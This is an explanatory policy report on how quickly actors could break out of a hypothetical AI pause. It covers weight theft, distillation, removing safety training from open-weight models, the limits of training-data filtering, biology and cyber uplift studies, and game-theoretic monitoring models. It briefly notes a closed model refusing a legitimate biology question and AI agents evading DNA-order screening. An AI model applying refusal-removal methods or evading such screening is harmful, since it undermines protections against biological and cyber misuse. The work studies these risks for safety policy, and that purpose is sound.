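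The open-weight lag also applies only to actors who have to rely on downloading released models. Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro eleven days before it published the weights, and it had the model for longer than that. A government that could take over its country's laboratories would start from their best private models.

### What a thief would still need

An actor who steals a trained model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would then need only the model's architecture, meaning the way its network is arranged, and enough computing power to run it. Engineers might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than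 half a cent for about 750 words.

If the stolen model is already dangerous, training time falls to zero, and the time that remains depends on the thief's goal. One copy on a few chips might be enough to help with a biological weapon, and the remaining delay would be laboratory work. To automate AI research, the thief would need enough chips to run thousands of copies and their experiments. A state with a large data centre could begin within weeks, but a criminal group would first have to rent or steal the computing power.

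Running a large model efficiently on many chips also takes skill, especially without the developer's software. National laboratories and large technology companies already employ people who can do this. For them, learning to use the stolen model would probably add weeks, not years, to the breakout time.

If the model is not yet dangerous, the thief still has to improve it. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, stealing a model with 90% of the required training would cut training time from 19 months to two, giving outsiders 17 fewer months to notice the site.

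By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had permanently leaked, and possibly a second. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. These cases are a poor guide to how often states steal weights, because a spy agency that had copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Which attackers laboratories can resist

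RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers that a laboratory at this level could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
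| SL4 | Leading state agencies conducting ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies treating the theft as a top priority |

The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories do not disclose which security level they have reached, so outsiders can only estimate it. She said some laboratories still kept weights on their researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

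Better evidence comes from the timetable for reaching SL5, the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. The June 2026 version aims for laboratories to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, proposes a national effort to get there. People would not be writing these plans if they thought laboratories were already at SL5. Until laboratories reach it, it is safest to assume that a leading state could steal a model if it tried hard enough.

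Attackers are also improving. Nevo expects AI models to give more power to groups with few resources, so protection that keeps criminals out this year may fail next year. Weights are easier to defend than most secrets, though. They take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most people who use a model don't need to be able to copy its weights.

Research methods are much harder to protect than model weights. They are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a researcher can pass some of them on in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. An actor that steals methods still has to train a model, but can do so with fewer FLOP. An actor that steals both weights and methods could start from the leader's model and improve it about as efficiently as the leader would.

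A pause would give thieves more time, because the best existing model could stay the best for years, whereas a model stolen in an open race is out of date within months. If the chance of a successful theft were, for illustration, 10% a year, the chance over a five-year pause would be 41%. Security that seems adequate for a model with a short commercial life might therefore not be adequate for one that has to stay secret throughout a long agreement.

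### Copying a model through its answers

An actor can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model can break that company's terms of use, but the developer gets some of the benefit of research it did not do.

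Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. They concentrated on Claude's strongest areas, including programming, multi-step reasoning and the use of software tools.

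This is a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. If each exchange contained a thousand words, all 16 million would come to about 100 gigabytes. GPT-4's training data reportedly exceeded 10 terabytes, which is about 100 times as much. Distillation on this scale could not replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of general text, so the developer still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it. The answers give it worked examples of difficult tasks, which would otherwise take a lot of expert labour or research to produce.

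How much the three companies gained is unclear. Anthropic argues that recent progress at Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it has an interest in the question because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. MiniMax's behavior is more informative. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently because it expected to gain more from a better model.

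The dispute continued into the autumn. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that three US security agencies took action over distillation and that OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop it. Anthropic had also tightened its defences, and Chinese companies then went about two months without releasing a notable flagship model. Some observers took this as proof that the companies had depended on distillation. She Zongming cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because it improved on Kimi K3 despite the new defences. Moonshot has attributed the gains in K3 to its own design work.

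K3.1 Pro is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory can keep improving when distillation becomes harder, but not that distillation had contributed little before. Moonshot built the new model on its earlier model, K3, and answers collected from another company's model remain useful after a laboratory loses access to it.

### When the leading models stop improving

If a pause froze the leading models but let companies keep selling access to them, a follower could at first learn a lot from their answers. As its own model approached the same level, it would learn less, because it could already produce more of those answers itself. MiniMax was able to switch to a better model to learn from, but during the pause there would be none. The follower could therefore get close to the frozen models by imitating them, but would need research to surpass them.

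A frozen model would still help somewhat with that research. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against criteria, and Anthropic says distillers also use its models to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. In areas such as programming, where a computer can check the result, a follower could have its own model attempt these tasks many times and train on the successes. The follower's model might then become better than its teacher at those tasks. Distillation would therefore lose much, but not all, of its value after the follower caught up.

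This makes measurements from the current race a poor guide to a pause. MIRI's estimate that the FLOP needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold or more a year and Raschka's three-month lag both come from a period when followers could learn from ever-better models. Using either figure to predict how fast a covert project would pass a frozen frontier would probably give a breakout time that is too short.

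Withdrawing the leading models from sale would have a stronger effect, because followers could no longer query them, but lawful users would lose access too. Followers would keep the answers they had already saved, and they could still distill open-weight models on their own machines, where no company could detect it. The best available teacher would then be the best open-weight model, and an actor that had already downloaded that model would gain little by imitating it.

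## Removing safeguards from a downloadable model

An actor that downloads a strong open-weight model may find that it doesn't help with the requests the actor cares about. How much this delays a breakout depends on the reason. Some models have the relevant knowledge but were trained to refuse such requests, while others lack it because their developers kept it out of the training data. Both kinds can give equally useless answers in a test, but the first kind delays the actor less, because changing a model's behaviour takes far less work than teaching it a subject.

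### Refusal and ignorance

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training. By then it has learned a lot of chemistry, virology and programming from general text. This short final stage changes which requests the model answers but leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of abilities the model still has. A small amount of further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper because the model doesn't need to learn any new facts.

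The monitoring and bans that protect a closed model can't be applied to someone who runs downloaded weights, so only the safeguards trained into the model remain. According to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, users who host the model themselves can get around those safeguards too, however well the safeguards resist clever prompts (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

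If the model lacks the knowledge, the actor has to find or write suitable texts and train the model on them, which takes more data and computing power. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats measures taken before training as uniquely durable because no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

Removing refusals from open-weight chatbots has been cheap since they first became widely used. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing power, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about 100 training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. By 2024, several groups had tried to build refusals that would survive fine-tuning, but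 other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps (individual adjustments of the weights).

These early studies mostly measured whether a model would answer, and a model that answers everything may still know too little to be dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become before it released the model's weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with AI expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

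Further training easily cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. The team then trained it on specialist biology data and taught it to research questions on the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

The biology tests covered planning an attack, practical know-how and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On long written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, although the team had built a training set to address that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model with its refusals removed, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the two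 models did about equally well on average.

Fine-tuning hardly helped with cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

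OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

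This was a much harder test than checking whether a model refuses, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what those models could do. It also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their method of comparison could allow a series of releases, each judged acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, to reach an unacceptable level of danger.

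Of the two kinds of fine-tuning, only the $1 million kind would be large enough for inspectors to check during a pause. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would use them up in three weeks and do about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is under the 10²⁴ limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues but well above 10²², where inspectors would start checking training runs. With $200, an actor could buy 100 chip-hours and do about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far too little to need approval.

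### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

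The team measured biological knowledge with questions related to weapons but safe to publish. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing material. After about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models were still substantially resistant. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the main suppression method but taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

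The attack was still small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/800 of the level at which the draft agreement would require approval. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more.

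Researchers who tested such an attack think good data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They used 24,453 scientific documents that other researchers had already collected. That collection, its companion collections and their test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be harder to gather, because it takes expertise to recognise and much of it is not public. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

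Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers. Combining filtering with the main method applied after training helped, but no combination the team tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The team adds that an attacker could read easily found facts without the model. The weakness therefore matters most when the information is available but hard for a non-expert to use.

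These models were small and deliberately less capable than commercial ones, and the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering has to be thorough. When training gpt-oss, the company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model scored about the same on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

### Can filtering be made to last?

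Actively suppressing dangerous knowledge throughout training may work better than leaving it out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. This result is for a model with one billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models, but they found that the trade-off between resistance and lost general ability improved as models got larger.

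Results were less encouraging for protein models, which learn from biological sequences. Scientists use them to study and design proteins. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded many viruses from the training data before publishing the weights. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering the training data of AISI's own protein models removed the targeted ability and left others mostly intact, but the protection did not always survive fine-tuning. Protein models are also much smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to retrain. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model's weights, and this result weakens that argument.

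Developers also have to decide what to remove from the training data. Harmful passages often appear inside otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents wastes good data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. But researchers still do not know which texts give a model which capabilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

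Cybersecurity may be especially hard to filter, because hacking depends so much on general programming. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model still did as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, although neither completed the hardest simulated network. If Moonshot filtered only the later training, K3.1 Pro would have kept any cyber knowledge already in Kimi K3, the model it builds on; either way, an attacker could still download K3.

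### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

OpenAI's conclusion applied to gpt-oss, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network attack that AISI had given GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, OpenAI's fine-tuned model had failed in every simulated network, though those networks were different.

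K3 was weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built into it.

Nobody had to remove any safeguards for these tests. K3 attempted the attacks when asked. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

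*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), an informal comparison, suggests that open-weight models now contain a lot of biological knowledge. A molecular biologist graded models' reports on a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model each scored 85% at their highest settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The comparison relied on one expert and one harmless question, but the refusal shows how a closed model can refuse to help a user whom an open-weight model would help.

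CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and says its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 left out this step, which OpenAI's study was designed to measure. The omission may not matter much for hacking, because the models already cooperate and fine-tuning barely helped gpt-oss. It matters more for biology, where removing refusals and adding web research made a large difference to gpt-oss.

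### What novices managed in the laboratory

Someone with an unlocked model still has to turn its advice into something that works. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' developers had switched off the programs that normally screen for dangerous requests.

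The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
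|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. But more members of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and they succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

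That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry a government. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

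A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials and did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A more determined or better-trained user might have got more out of the same models.

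### Newer models and more skilled users

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them (Rodriguez et al., 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The wrong advice is another explanation for the trial's result, which many people read as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily get from text. Models from 2026 gave much more accurate advice.

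Hong and colleagues had seen the same problem. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The best open-weight models are now well ahead of the closed ones that participants used, so if bad advice caused many of the failures, the trial's result is already out of date. Even with better advice, some people would still contaminate their cells or misjudge what they saw, so the reanalysis does not show how many more would finish, and measuring that would require another laboratory trial.

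The effects of AI appear larger on tasks done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. An attacker with a biology degree may therefore be a greater concern than the complete beginners Hong and colleagues studied.

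Scores on tests like these are still far from an estimate of real danger, because an attack also requires money, equipment, secrecy and the wish to cause mass harm. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a review of this gap.

### Breakout time for misuse

If the end point is an unlocked model, breakout time is hours or days, because downloading the model and removing its refusals are both quick. If the developer filtered its training data well, training the model on the missing material might still take less than a day, but gathering that material could take months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A group that cannot remove refusals or do this training might find that someone else has already published an unlocked copy, as has happened with many earlier models.

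An actor preparing a biological attack would spend most of the time getting materials and equipment and practising. In the trial, about 19 in 20 novices failed to finish three simplified tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided. Most such people would never succeed, so it makes no sense to estimate how long they would take. Trained biologists would be faster, but they need less help, so removing a model's safeguards may change their timetable less.

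A cyberattack requires no laboratory work. Once Kimi K3 was inside the simulated network, it could work through the attack without further human help. A model with its safeguards removed may therefore be most of what an attacker needs against a small, poorly defended target, though the attacker still has to get into the network and avoid detection by anyone monitoring it.

Misuse also involves many more possible actors than a state's breakout. Governments can estimate how long one rival state would take, but they do not know who has downloaded a model. With so many possible actors, a small change in each actor's chance of success could matter more than a change in speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups attempted an attack and a model raised each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.14%. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 1 to 1.4, even if no group worked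 any faster.

After a release, governments can still make the physical steps harder. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the typical human expert at tasks that included evading those checks, so the checks will need to improve as the models do.

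## How long other countries have to respond

A group that downloads an unlocked model gives governments almost no warning. A state that secretly resumes AI development during a pause gives them more, because its project takes months and needs chips, electricity and staff. Whether those months are enough depends on how quickly other countries find the project and what they can do about it.

### Detection, decision and action

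Other countries can respond in time only if:

detection delay + decision time + time to act < breakout time

Nuclear negotiators used similar steps. A 1989 US government paper on verifying the START treaty, which Gan cites, separated collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Suppose an AI breakout takes 12 months, and governments need one month to decide that the evidence is good enough and two more to respond. If monitors find the project after seven months, the response finishes two months before the breakout, but if they find it after ten, the response finishes a month after it.

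The detection delay depends mostly on where the work happens. If inspectors already measure a data centre's power use, software can usually recognise a training run long before it finishes, even if the operator tries to disguise it, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Inspectors have no such measurements for a secret site, and monitors first have to find the building, which could take years.

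Governments then have to decide whether they are looking at a violation or an accounting error. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and a similar rule in an AI agreement could save time. But they also worry about abuse of monitoring devices that can switch chips off, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, which would add to the delay.

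Plans for the last stage are the least developed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, but their analysis ends when monitors detect a violation. They leave open who would declare a breach, how the parties would settle a dispute, and what response would be strong enough to deter cheating. Possible responses include sanctions and destroying data centres. In Gan's model, the other country restarts its own AI development. This can keep it ahead of the cheater, but it ends the pause and does not stop the cheater's project. If the danger lies in either country building the system at all, a response that counts as timely in this model can still fail to prevent it.

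### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

In Gan's model, the follower's progress is the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. Own research removes a fixed amount each month, while learning removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If a stays constant, the gap closes after:

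catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the halt begins, the follower is getting u times as much progress from the leader as from its own research.

The capability lag follows from the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag is the gap divided by its speed:

lag = G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀)

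Dividing the first result by the second gives:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a u of almost zero and a ratio of one, so it closes a six-month lag in six months. A ratio of two requires a u of about 3.9, meaning that about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The table shows this case with an initial gap of 100.

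| Months after the leader halts | Gap left | Monthly progress from the leader's ideas | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

After six months, the follower still has almost a third of the gap left to close. It would have finished by then if it had kept up its initial speed of 16.7 a month.

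The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to the model, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, on the grounds that much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan took a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from these estimates and worked backwards to find what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader. That share is sensitive to the lag. If catching up takes twelve months, it would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

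### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Catch-up time falls during a pause because a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

How fast it runs depends on the research elasticity, which measures how much research speeds up when computing power grows:

research speed ∝ (computing power)^ε

Gan sets the elasticity ε at 0.5, so four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast. With computing power doubling every six months, the speed of the follower's own research, a, doubles with each year before it starts cheating. The share it can learn from the leader each month, δ, does not change.

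Adding this growth to the earlier formula gives, approximately:

catch-up time ≈ ln(1 + (γ + δ)G₀ ÷ a) ÷ (γ + δ)

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, 0.058. Gan's fitted values are 0.106 for δ, 0.0585 for G₀ and 0.0016 for a at the start of the pause. His capability scale runs from 0, at automated engineering, to 1, at AI that outdoes all human scientists. With a at its starting value, doubled after one year and doubled again after two, the formula gives catch-up times of 11.8, 8.4 and 5.5 months. Gan's full calculation also allows for better AI models speeding up research, and gives 12, 8.61 and 5.74 months.

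An inspection schedule that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose monitors take ten months to detect a secret project and the leader can restart at once. If the project starts on the first day of the pause, monitors detect it two months before the follower catches up. If it starts a year later, the follower passes the leader before monitors detect it, even though the monitoring and the visible gap are unchanged.

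### Whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring

More monitoring could make up for a shorter response window, but it costs money, and each government has to think the agreement is worth the price. Gan treats this as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. A country's payoff is:

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of survival + value of its share of control) − development costs

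In his example, survival is worth 1 and full control over the future is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
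| A country cheats and gets away with it | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The threat to restart is believable because a country that learns its rival is cheating gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting, as the last two rows show.

A country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully, and loses 1.5 if monitors catch it and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

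Gan assumes that monitors have the same chance of finding a secret project in every month. If they would make m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one finding during a response window of w months is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. For a 12-month window, that means about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A shorter window requires a proportionally higher rate.

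The most that either country will pay sets a limit on m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × m. They will therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window in which that much monitoring still deters cheating is:

critical window = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

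| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the last row, monitors could still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race and get 1.0. Even before month 18.9, an agreement in the model can hold but is not guaranteed to, because both countries will race at any date if each expects the other to cheat.

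### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months assumes a planned 36-month pause and a leader that can restart as soon as it learns of a violation. Gan varied these and other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
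| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, then from 31.8 months onward too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed, because the leader will restart on schedule before the follower can pass it.

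Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, because the follower's catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for every month the pause lasts. Governments would lose the same amount if they took a month to argue over the evidence. A leader that disbanded its research teams or dismantled its training systems during a pause could lose most of the time the agreement was supposed to provide.

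Equal computing power is worse for the agreement than any of the delays. On its own, the follower in the main example advances only as fast as the leader would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and it relies on the leader for the rest of its progress. A follower that had the same computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it would close a six-month lag in 4.4 months, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when covering the same ground. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the original price of monitoring, the two countries would never agree to pause. At half that price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and they could agree.

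Two countries with equally capable models have no gap to close, so they have time to respond only if a small lead is harmless. How long they have depends almost entirely on what a lead allows a country to do. Gan finds that an agreement could last until month 12.4 if a country needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress to dominate the other, but could never start if six months of progress is enough.

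### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government with the payoffs in Gan's example, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might cheat because it values control more than Gan assumes, thinks its secret project is unusually well hidden, or expects the other side to cheat first.

Preventing such a breakout takes much more monitoring than deterring one. To cut a breakout's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, monitors would have to make about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. If both countries spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, they would have a 49% chance of catching a project in time.

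*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates what larger secret training runs would require in the United States. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American homes. It would stand out on its own electricity meter, so a careful operator would hide it behind the meter of a much larger business. Roughly 235,000 businesses are large enough to hide such a site. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 130 sites, and inspectors would need to find only one to expose the project.

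The table shows how many random inspections a year it would take to find at least one site within two years if the operator can choose the size of its sites and hide small ones in very large businesses.

| Size of the secret training run | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

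For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Raising the target from 90% to 99% less than doubles the number of visits, so if 90% is affordable, 99% may be too. Smaller training runs are much harder to catch because they need fewer sites.

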